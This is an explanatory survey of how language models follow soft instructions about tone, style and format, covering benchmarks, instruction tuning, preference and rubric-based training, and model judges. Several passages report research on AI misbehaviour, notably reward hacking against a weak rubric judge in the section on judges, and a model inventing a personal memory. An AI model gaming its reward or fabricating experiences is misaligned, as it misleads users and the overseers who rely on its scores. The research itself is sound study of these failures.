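# How language models follow instructions about tone, style and format

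## What is a soft constraint, and what would it mean to generalise one?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people use them heavily for writing and rewriting. Many of their requests are about how a text should sound or look rather than what it should say.

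Suppose a user asks a model to "make this email less curt, keep it under 80 words, no exclamation marks". The task is to rewrite the email. Everything else in the request is a constraint, a condition the answer must meet besides doing the task. The word limit and the ban on exclamation marks are hard constraints, because a short program can check them by counting words and searching for a single character. "Less curt" is a soft constraint, because someone has to read the email to judge it, and a rewrite can meet it barely, well or to excess. The rewrite must also keep the facts the same, though the user never typed that condition.

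Suppose the email reads: "I still don't have the figures. Send them by Thursday. This is my second reminder!" In one rewrite, the sender politely asks for the figures by Thursday and wonders whether the earlier reminder got lost. In another, the sender says it would be lovely to see the figures whenever there is a moment. Both are short, less curt than the original and free of exclamation marks. But the second leaves out the deadline, and even the first adds a guess about a lost message that wasn't in the original.

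Requests from real users are full of such unstated conditions. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 7,523 requests that people typed into a public chatbot site, notes that constraints can be implicit as well as explicit. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the factual condition explicit by including among its test's 21 constraints a requirement that product names, features and numbers be accurate. It also separates getting the task right from obeying the rules about form, since an answer can do either without the other. The two are closer together in a tone edit, which is a request to change how an existing text sounds while keeping what it says, because keeping the content is half of the instruction.

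### Prompts and system prompts

A prompt is the text that goes into a model. Models can act on an instruction in the prompt, instead of just continuing the text, largely because of instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions with good responses. In a chat product, the prompt includes the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message. It often begins with a system prompt, which is text from the company or developer running the product that users do not normally see. In the test by Purpura and colleagues, for example, the system prompt contains the model's role as a writing assistant, the task and the constraints, while the user's message contains only the product to write about.

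A style rule in a system prompt is usually a standing instruction, meant to apply to all later answers. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tests a typical corporate rule that combines a hard constraint with a soft one. It bans exclamation marks and informal expressions, and demands a "strictly professional and formal tone" throughout. Users give standing instructions too. *SEQUOR* (2026), which draws on constraints from real chats, includes "All responses must be snarky" and a request to match the manner and vocabulary of a particular video-game character.

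### Where hard ends and soft begins

Most researchers distinguish soft constraints from hard ones by how they are checked. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, define soft constraints as those that fixed symbolic rules cannot reliably verify. *RECAST* (2025) calls them "model-based" because a language model has to judge whether they are met. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) instead classifies constraints by subject, counting those on length and keywords as hard and those on method, style and structure as soft. On that definition, "use a numbered list" would probably be a soft constraint, even though a program could easily check for the numbers.

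Defining constraints by how they are checked is the more useful of the two approaches, but it doesn't produce clean lists either. *LSRIF* lists paragraph counts and "all lowercase" as both hard and soft. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same team, adds word counts, sentence counts and the data format JSON to the overlap. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built one half of its test around "semantic instructions" such as tone and audience, but simple programs could still check 2,044 of its 10,003 items. Real requests mix hard and soft constraints freely, and the label often describes how a rule is checked as much as the rule itself.

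"Concise" shows the difficulty from one side. A program can count the words in a concise email, but no particular count is what the word means. Sixty words in reply to a yes-or-no question is rambling, while 300 words on a property lease may be admirably tight. Researchers often deal with this by replacing the quality with a number. Purpura and colleagues turn "easy to read" into a score between 70 and 80 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which is a formula:

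206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Anyone can compute the score, and it roughly tracks readability, but nonsense written in short words and short sentences would also score very well. Using the score makes the constraint checkable by replacing what the user wanted with a proxy.

A program can easily detect bullet characters, but a user who writes "no bullet points" hasn't said whether the rule also covers numbered lists or rows of dashes, or whether it still applies an hour later when they ask for a packing list. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), a constraint by definition applies from the moment it appears until the end of the conversation. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but real users sometimes mean only the next answer. Some want flowing prose, and mention bullet points because those were what annoyed them.

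The other feature of a soft constraint is that an answer can meet it to a degree, but researchers' scoring tends to discard this. Purpura and colleagues have a model grade soft constraints from 1 to 10, then convert each grade to a pass or a fail. For *LSRIF*, Ren and colleagues told their human annotators that a response need not be perfect to satisfy a constraint, but that it fails if it follows the constraint only partially. Pass-or-fail scoring is workable for "write in an angry tone" but poorly suited to "less curt", because an email that has become gushing fails just as much as one that is still abrupt.

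### The kinds of soft constraint

Published lists differ in their headings but cover much the same ground. Applied to the email about the figures, the main kinds look like this:

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and emotion | The attitude or feeling the text conveys | "Make it warmer" |
| Register | How formal the language is | "More formal, please" |
| Genre | The type of writing whose conventions apply | "Turn it into an encyclopedia entry" |
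| Named author or character | Whose manner to imitate | "As Shakespeare would put it" |
| Audience | Who has to understand it | "For someone who joined the team today" |
| Level of detail | How much to explain | "Just the gist" |
| Exclusions | What to keep out | "No office jargon" |

An early benchmark, *FollowBench* (2023), describes style as covering tone, sentiment, formality and empathy. *CFBench* (2024) divides it into tone and emotion, form and style, audience, and authorial style, and puts exclusions under a separate heading, "inverse constraints". *IF-RewardBench* (2026) adds narrative perspective. Researchers disagree on where audience belongs. *CFBench* counts it as style, *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts it under "situation" along with role-playing, and Lior and colleagues treat "suitable for high school students" as a matter of style and tone. "Style" scores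 from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Exclusions can be hard constraints, such as "no exclamation marks", or soft ones, such as "nothing about politics".

In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from librarians who recommend books, between tone, the writer's attitude to the topic, and mood, how the text makes a reader feel. The two can differ, as when a furious letter amuses its reader. Curtness is hard to classify as either, because the sender of the email may only have been in a hurry, and the complaint comes from the recipient. Crowd workers who rated GPT-3's writing for the study saw a definition of each style beside the text, but their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, but some is inherent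 in judging style.

### Writing and editing

"Make this email friendlier" differs from "write a friendly email asking for the figures" because it comes with an original, and "friendlier" has no definite meaning without one. If a model edits an email that mentioned Thursday and leaves Thursday out, anyone can see the loss by comparing the two versions, whereas a new email that omits Thursday has no earlier version to compare it with. The comparison also shows how far the tone moved and how many sentences the model changed that weren't curt to begin with.

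*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests both situations. In one, the model gets a task and its constraints together. In the other, it gets a finished answer from earlier in the conversation and a request to rewrite it to meet a constraint. However, the scoring programs check only the constraint and don't compare the rewrite with the original answer, so a rewrite could drop half of the original and still pass.

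Editing also receives less attention than its everyday importance would suggest. It is the smallest of the eight categories in *WildIFEval*, which defines it as instructions about what to change or preserve in an existing text. This may be partly because Lior and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, and people often ask for an edit in the second or third, after seeing a draft they do not quite like.

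### Five ways a constraint can be new

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines generalisation, roughly, as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. Its review of more than 400 papers found little agreement about which kinds of novelty matter. With style instructions, the new element can be the kind of constraint, its value, its wording, its combination with others, or the kind of text it applies to. A model might handle one kind of novelty and fail at another.

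Generalising to a new kind of constraint is the most demanding case. A model might be trained on tone and length but never narrative perspective, and then be asked to write the reminder email from the point of view of the missing spreadsheet. Pyatkin and colleagues built a test of this for hard constraints. IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has 25 types of constraint, and they wrote 58 others, including a rule that statements must outnumber questions two to one. They also removed a whole category of constraint from a model's training, such as every rule about length, and then tested the model on a benchmark that included that category.

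Sometimes the kind of constraint is familiar and only its value is new. The same team trained a model on limits of between 20 and 40 sentences and tested it on limits of between 1 and 20. For a soft constraint, the new value might be an intensity, such as "slightly friendlier" after training on plain "friendlier", or a different adjective. Purpura and colleagues use a template with a slot for tone, which they fill with one of four options such as "formal and authoritative" or "neutral and objective". "Snarky" would be a new value for that slot, but another researcher could reasonably call it a new kind of constraint. Whether something counts as a new value or a new kind depends on the taxonomy, so a claim that a model handles "new constraints" means little without a list of the constraints it was trained on.

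With new wording, the constraint stays the same but the user expresses it differently, as in "less curt", "take the edge off this" or "my boss thinks I sound annoyed". In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produce such variants in bulk and call them cousin prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep, and a cousin asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject with the same minimum. Other cousins change more than the wording. One asks for around 450 words instead, and another adds a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs.

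That added request is a small example of a new combination of familiar constraints. The constraints in the email at the start are in some tension, because friendliness usually takes extra words and the email has a length limit. *SEQUOR* includes stranger combinations, such as an instruction to begin with the word "True", use every possible figure of speech and be comical throughout. Real users seldom pair tone with layout, according to Lior and colleagues, so a model whose training resembled real use would have had little practice at combining them.

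Last, a model may have to apply a familiar constraint to unfamiliar text. A model that can make an email warmer might not be able to do the same for a safety notice or a letter refusing a loan. Lu and colleagues found a clear case in GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, now several generations old). Raters scored how well its passages fitted the requested style, from −2 to 2. When asked for a "functional" style, the model averaged about 1.5 or better for passages about strawberries and about writing a paper, but only 0.27 and 0.40 for passages about sunsets, under two phrasings of the request. Lu and colleagues suspected that the model associated the style with the subjects it usually appears with, and had no separate grasp of it.

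All five senses of "generalise" depend on knowing what was in the model's training data. For hard constraints, researchers can invent an odd rule, keep it out of training and attach it to unpublished requests, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. They cannot do the same for "friendlier", because ordinary text is full of friendly emails and advice on how to write them. The companies behind the leading models also do not publish their training data in full. When a model succeeds with a common tone, it may be repeating something that appeared many thousands of times in training. An unusual tone or an unlikely kind of text is a better test, although even then nobody outside the company can be certain that the case is new.

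## Where does the ability to follow style instructions come from?

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good responses to instructions, and finally to produce responses that people or other models score highly. Each stage helps it handle a request like "make this email less curt". The later stages also create the default style that many users ask the model to drop.

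### Text prediction

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including curt and gracious emails, legal notices, fan fiction and encyclopedia entries. Many of the texts say the same thing in different ways, such as drafts and their revisions, or "before" and "after" examples in style guides. A model predicts the next word of a condolence letter better if it has picked up the letter's register, so it probably has much of the knowledge it needs to change a text's tone before anyone trains it on instructions.

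A model at this stage, known as a base model, does not reliably answer requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, also in French. This is a reasonable prediction, because writing prompts on web pages often appear in lists.

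### Instruction tuning

Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For each example, the training minimises

−log p(response | instruction)

which means that it raises the probability of the contractor's response when the model sees that instruction. The contractors wrote many of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. In a sample of customer prompts from a later stage of the training, 6.6% asked for rewriting.

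The finished InstructGPT, which had also been through the preference training described below, could follow some kinds of instructions that were rare in its training. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model wrote the frog story in French and answered questions about a program. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that models can generalise instruction-following. The evidence was thin, though, because they picked the example prompts by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and it did worse when a request contained several explicit constraints. The examples involved languages or tasks that were rare in the training data, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could adopt an unfamiliar tone.

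The variety of instructions in the training data seems to matter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces instruction tuning to collections such as FLAN and T0, which put many existing language tasks into a common format. According to *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), these collections were meant to help models handle unseen tasks, while the data behind InstructGPT was meant to help it handle unseen instructions from users. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN 78% of the time, and to one trained on T0 79% of the time.

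Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that little of this ability has to come from instruction data. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted. Another language model then compared its answers with those of a copy trained on the same responses with their instructions. The model trained without instructions won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without this further training, the base model won 2.4%.

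Even training on the wrong kind of response could teach a model to follow instructions. After training only on poems paired with their titles, the model won 22.9% of comparisons, and it wrote in verse only when a request resembled its training data. Training on chess games did not help, and the resulting model won 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues also left Llama-2-7B unchanged and adjusted its predictions with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model increasingly likely to end its response as it went on, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, it won 24.4% of comparisons.

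One explanation is that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses, but give all such responses too little probability to produce them. Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time before any tuning, and 77.4% after it. Developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and Llama-2's developers may have done so, which could explain this result. But the results were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The test used general requests, so it doesn't show that models handle a request like "less curt" in the same way. It does make it plausible that the model learns what curtness is from ordinary text, and that tuning mostly gets it to act on the request.

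Later work shows that imitation has limits. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on responses from real chats. Its joint pass rate on *FollowBench*, the share of answers that meet all their constraints, rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. But when they trained the developers' already tuned version to imitate a model ten times larger, its pass rate on style constraints fell from 87.3% to 85.3%, and its score on IFEval's hard constraints fell from 75.0% to 66.9%.

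### Preference training

It is often easier to recognise a good tone than to write in one. Someone who couldn't say exactly when "friendly" becomes "gushing" can still choose between two versions of an email. Preference training makes use of such choices. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the contractors' choice:

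P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.

Contractors preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints more often. However, the reward used in training combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else into a single score, so a response can score highly for being thorough and polite even if the user asked for something blunt.

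### Checklists as rewards

For hard constraints, a program can supply the reward, a method known as training with verifiable rewards. For soft ones, researchers break the request into criteria, have a model judge score each one, and combine the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a verifiable reward is the special case of this formula with one criterion, scored by a program.

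For the email about the missing figures, a checklist might contain "less curt" with weight 100, "still gives the Thursday deadline" with weight 100, and "under 80 words" with weight 50. Suppose a judge gives a rewrite 80 out of 100 for tone and 100 for the deadline, and a program gives it 0 for length because it has 95 words. The weighted average is 72. A rewrite with the same tone and length scores that omits the deadline gets 32.

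Viswanathan and colleagues built such checklists for 130,000 requests from real conversations. For each request, several small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways a response could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. The larger model also scored pairs of new responses, 25 times per question to reduce random variation, and programs helped score whatever could be checked exactly. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the better response in each pair.

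The joint pass rate on *FollowBench* rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. It rose less on style constraints (from 87.3% to 90.7%) than on content constraints (from 60.0% to 66.4%). Style was already the model's best category, which left less room for improvement.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used expert-written examples to train one model to write rubrics, or lists of criteria, and another to check answers against them. Training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from this system raised its score by 6.7 percentage points on a test whose requests combine tone, format, length and other constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 10,000 rubrics and found that training for strict obedience and creative writing at the same time often made the model worse overall, so the team trained for obedience first. The resulting model,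 based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained about four points on each of two writing benchmarks but lost almost two on IFEval.

### LSRIF and SEIF

Two systems from 2026 illustrate a full training recipe. To build the data for *LSRIF*, Ren and colleagues gave ordinary requests to GPT-4.1, which added one to five constraints to each, drawn from 23 hard types and 21 soft ones. GPT-4.1 also arranged the constraints logically, so that some apply together, some apply in sequence ("first soften the email, then shorten it"), and some depend on a condition ("if it mentions a deadline, put that first").

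The model in training then writes a group of responses to each request. Programs score each hard constraint 0 or 1, and a reward model built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does the same for each soft one. Scores for constraints that apply together are averaged, and a conditional constraint counts only if its condition holds. In a sequence, each failure multiplies the scores of all later steps by a factor λ between 0 and 1. For example, if λ is 0.5 and a response fails the first of three steps but passes the other two, its score is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33, whereas simple averaging would give 0.67. Training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely.

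Across six models, scores rose by 2.4 to 25.2 points on IFEval and by 2 to 11 on CFBench. The largest gain is not evidence about tone, since IFEval contains only hard constraints. The logical structure explains less of the improvement than the method's name suggests. One model's CFBench score rose from 36 to 47 with the full method, but it also reached 45 without the logically structured data and 42 with ordinary reward averaging. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on constraints and rewarding the model for meeting them.

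*SEIF*, by Ren and colleagues, doesn't use a stronger outside model. It starts from 5,120 requests and gives copies of one model four roles. The Instructor adds constraints to a request, and the Filter removes requests that are contradictory or meaningless. The Follower writes a response, and the Judger decides which constraints the response met. If the response met three out of four, the Follower's reward is 0.75 and the Instructor's is 0.25, so training pushes the Instructor towards requests that the Follower can't yet handle. The Instructor and Follower take turns training over three rounds, with new copies of the latest Follower used as the Filter and Judger.

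Both systems started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of their experiments, which allows a comparison. The figures are the percentages of answers that met all their constraints:

| Training | IFEval | *CFBench* | *FollowBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Imitation of stronger models' answers to LSRIF's requests | 75.2 | 43.0 | 55.7 |
| LSRIF | 79.7 | 54.0 | 57.5 |
| SEIF | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |

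SEIF comes close to LSRIF without GPT-4.1's help. When the Instructor did not evolve, the IFEval score was only 75.9, so the rising difficulty matters. But the gains were uneven on WritingBench, the most relevant of SEIF's six benchmarks for people who use models to write. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6.6 points there, while three of the other four models gained 1.1 or less and the fourth dropped slightly. SEIF's design also makes it weak on soft constraints, because if the model fails to detect that a rewrite is still curt, its Judger will too, and nothing in the loop corrects the mistake.

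Comparing scores from different papers is unreliable, even on the same benchmark. Viswanathan and colleagues reported a starting score of 71.4 for this model on *FollowBench*, compared with 55.1 here.

### Do reward models learn to judge instruction following?

All of this depends on the reward model or judge sensibly scoring responses to requests unlike those it was trained on. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 pairings. The results looked excellent at first, with a reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming picking the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

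Other pairings separated obedience from things that usually accompany it. In a simplified version of one test item, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt mentions a $100 reward for using them. Reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones. On average, the LLaMA-30B reward model chose the correct answer 66% of the time, but its choices matched the crude rule of picking the more predictable text 70% of the time. Larger models did no better on the pairings designed to expose such errors. Clymer and colleagues concluded that reward models do not learn to evaluate instruction following by default, and instead favour responses that resemble the writing of certain kinds of people on the internet.

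Those models are now old, but more recent results also give reason for caution. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklists with Skywork, a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models predict which response is better. Skywork scored higher than the checklists on RewardBench, yet training with it lowered the joint pass rate on *FollowBench* from 71.4% to 69.5%. A reward model that better predicts which answer people will like is apparently not always better for training a model to follow instructions.

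Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's errors increased during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions using rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge. At regular intervals, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recheck the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

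The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues did not study tone, but many tone requests are compound. If a user asked for a "warm but firm" email, a judge with this weakness would reward one that was only warm.

### The default style

When a request doesn't specify a style, as most don't, the model tends towards whatever style earned high scores on average during preference training. In an early example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the factors involved before giving the likely result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this habit came partly from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The contractors may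 have therefore favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

Checklists can produce long, heavily formatted answers in a similar way. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated or irrelevant. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. A model can therefore gain points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and it loses few points for excessive length.

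Even with the stronger judge, the preferred model in the medical experiment depended on whether the rubric was used. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. The analysis is correlational, so the imbalance in the rubrics may not be the only cause.

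Training with rubrics can also make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model with rubrics on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts from *AdvancedIF*. On the remaining prompts, the model's answers became a third shorter, and more of them met every criterion. The prompts often include limits on length and lists of things to avoid, which may explain why the answers became shorter. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and match the formality or friendliness of the context.

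These fixes still leave out the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors who judged the answers were not the users who sent the prompts, and could misread what those users wanted. A contractor or model judge can tell whether an email sounds friendlier in general, but only the user knows that the recipient hates small talk. If the reward favours pleasantries, the model learns to add them, and the user has to ask it to leave them out.

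Rewards can also push a model away from its default style, though they may just replace it with another. Huang and colleagues rewarded a model using a rubric against "AI-speak" that required short, plain sentences and concrete detail. They report that the model then sounded more human. But when they asked it about the time in its life it had felt most alive, it invented a memory titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", which began with an alpine wind that had stopped whispering.

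## How can anyone check that a tone instruction was followed?

Training rewards and benchmark scores both depend on a verdict about whether an answer did what the user asked. For tone, that verdict can come from a checking program, a text statistic, a model judge (a language model that assesses another model's answer) or a human reader. Suppose a model has rewritten the email about the missing figures to make it less curt:

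| Instrument | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | The email has 62 words and no exclamation marks | Whether it is still curt |
| Text statistic | Its sentences are longer than before | Whether they are polite or sarcastic |
| Model judge | It probably reads as polite, and the deadline is still there | Some partial failures, and the verdict may change on a second run |
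| Human reader | How it comes across to that reader | How it will come across to the recipient |

### Programs and text statistics

A checking program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but its author may have interpreted the rule too narrowly. Purpura and colleagues asked models to organise the body of a text into dashed lists, then measured the share of lines that began with a dash, which even a sensible heading or opening sentence lowers. DeepSeek-R1 8B passed only 7% of the time, and some of its failures may be due to the program.

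Text statistics use counting to approximate tone. The simplest is the number of contractions, such as "don't", which are more common in casual writing. Another is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school year a reader needs to have reached:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Two sentences from the email, "I still don't have the figures. Send them by Thursday", contain 10 words and 12 syllables. That is 5 words per sentence and 1.2 syllables per word, so the grade is 1.95 + 14.16 − 15.59, or about 0.5. A more formal version, "I have not yet received the figures. Please provide them by Thursday", has 12 words and 16 syllables, so its grade is 2.34 + 15.73 − 15.59, or about 2.5. The grade is higher, as expected, because formal English tends to use longer words and sentences.

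A rude message can get the same grade as the formal version. "I still don't have the figures. Send them by Thursday, you idiot" does, because it also has two sentences, 12 words and 16 syllables. Its Flesch reading-ease score is the same too, since that formula uses the same two averages.

Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele proposed a more direct measure of formality in 1999. It takes each part of speech as a percentage of all words:

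F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The idea is that formal writing spells things out with nouns and their modifiers, while casual language relies on the context to explain words like "it" and "here". Here are the three versions of the email on each measure, counting "don't" as one verb and "please" as an interjection:

| Version | Contractions | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Formality score |
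|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Formal | 0 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Insulting | 1 | 2.5 | 42 |

The formality score ranks the insult highest, partly because "idiot" is a noun. The contraction count does identify the formal version, but the insult would have the same count if "don't" became "do not". A dozen words are far too few for any of these statistics to be reliable. Averages over thousands of texts are more useful, and can show, for example, that a model asked for formal writing still uses as many contractions as before.

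### Scoring, comparing and splitting

The simplest way to use a model judge is to show it one answer and ask for a score. Purpura and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way and counted 5 out of 10 for tone as a pass, although 5 meant "neutral" on the scale they gave it, so a text could pass even if the judge was undecided. All seven models in the test passed on tone more than 99% of the time, including small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. When a program checked whether the same models had hit a target range for readability, the pass rates were between 42% and 81%. Some of that gap is real, since an enthusiastic marketing email is easy to write, but the lenient pass mark makes the tone results hard to interpret. A judge that sees only the rewrite can also miss lost content.

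A request like "less curt" is itself a comparison, so it suits a test in which the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. But judges can be biased towards whichever text comes first and towards the longer one. Running the comparison again with the order reversed exposes the first bias. Length bias is harder to deal with, because a politer email usually is longer, and a correction for length could penalise the edit the user wanted. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that judges may also prefer a polished answer to one that follows the instructions more closely, and may favour text that resembles their own writing. A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough, since both emails may still be rude.

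Another method is to split the request into yes-or-no questions, like the checklists used as rewards. *IF-RewardBench* tested this approach on 842 instructions, with about seven answers to each. Judges ranked the answers, either by comparing pairs or by checking each constraint separately and counting the passes. The test scored how well each ranking matched human labels, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.57 with separate questions and 0.51 with pairs, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.52 and 0.46. Specialised reward models, which can only give an overall assessment, scored 0.13 at best.

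The judges in that test worked from lists of constraints that people had already corrected. In ordinary use, someone has to write the list, and nothing checks it for omissions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no question about style still calls for a judgement, so splitting the instruction into constraints doesn't remove the subjective part of the task.

### Agreement between judges and people

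Ren and colleagues provide one of the few figures for soft constraints alone. They used 600 answers, each with three soft constraints, to test the small judge that supplied the rewards for *LSRIF*. Three people labelled each constraint as satisfied or not, and the majority label was treated as correct. When the judge marked a constraint as satisfied, it was right 87% of the time, and it identified 84% of the constraints that were satisfied. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.86. A model trained with this judge is therefore also rewarded for the roughly one in eight passes that are wrong.

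*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human annotators about formality on 89% of 100 texts. For the label "informal", agreement was only 55%. The annotators saw Claude's label and marked whether they agreed, which probably produced more agreement than if they had labelled the texts from scratch.

Purpura and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two experts on 250 responses, covering every constraint that needed a judge. The model agreed with the experts at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94.

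A model that judges answers can easily reach high agreement with people when most of the answers are good. Lee and colleagues had people label 653 constraints, including 51 about style, as met, partly met or not met. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same label as people for 78% to 86% of them. But people labeled 555 of the 653 as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85%. The three models are more useful than that comparison suggests, because they catch some failures. On a measure that gives all three labels equal weight, they scored about 0.6, while a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.31.

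Partly met constraints were the hardest to judge, much as compound criteria were in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Most judges labelled them "met" more often than they correctly labelled them "partly met", so an email that opens warmly but has a curt last line might well be marked as following an instruction to be less curt.

The verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on the same material with its reasoning mode off, its verdict varied on 9.5% of constraints. With reasoning on, the model was more accurate, but its verdict varied on 14.7%. Changes in presentation, such as listing the constraints in a different order, altered between 3% and 9% of the three models' verdicts.

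In *IF-RewardBench*, judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, and fell furthest behind people on style and on "situation", which includes role-playing. The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may be too coarse for these constraints. They also found that answers from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because those answers are better and more alike. If so, judging will get harder as models improve.

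A judge's reliability also depends on its prompt. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the judge for *FollowBench* agreed with experts in 88% of cases. Agreement fell by nine points when the prompt no longer described how the constraints had been added, and it fell to 67% with a prompt that asked about overall quality. Asking a judge whether an email is good may therefore reveal little about whether it followed an instruction to be less curt.

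Errors of this size can be as large as the effects researchers want to measure. *SEQUOR* tracks how well models keep following constraints over long conversations. To test possible judges, it had models write two answers for each of 500 constraints, one meant to obey the constraint and one meant to break it. The judge rejected 11.5% of the answers meant to obey, which *Instruction Capacity* notes is about the size of the decline *SEQUOR* found over 50 turns with one constraint. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since models don't always obey a constraint when told to.

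### Combining programs with a judge

Model judges are poor at tasks that programs do perfectly, such as counting words. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system that uses each where it works better. A language model breaks the instruction into constraints, writes a logical formula for how they relate, and sorts them into hard and soft. It then writes short Python programs to check the hard constraints and questions for a model judge to check the soft ones. A logic solver combines the results into one verdict, and the system reports which constraint failed.

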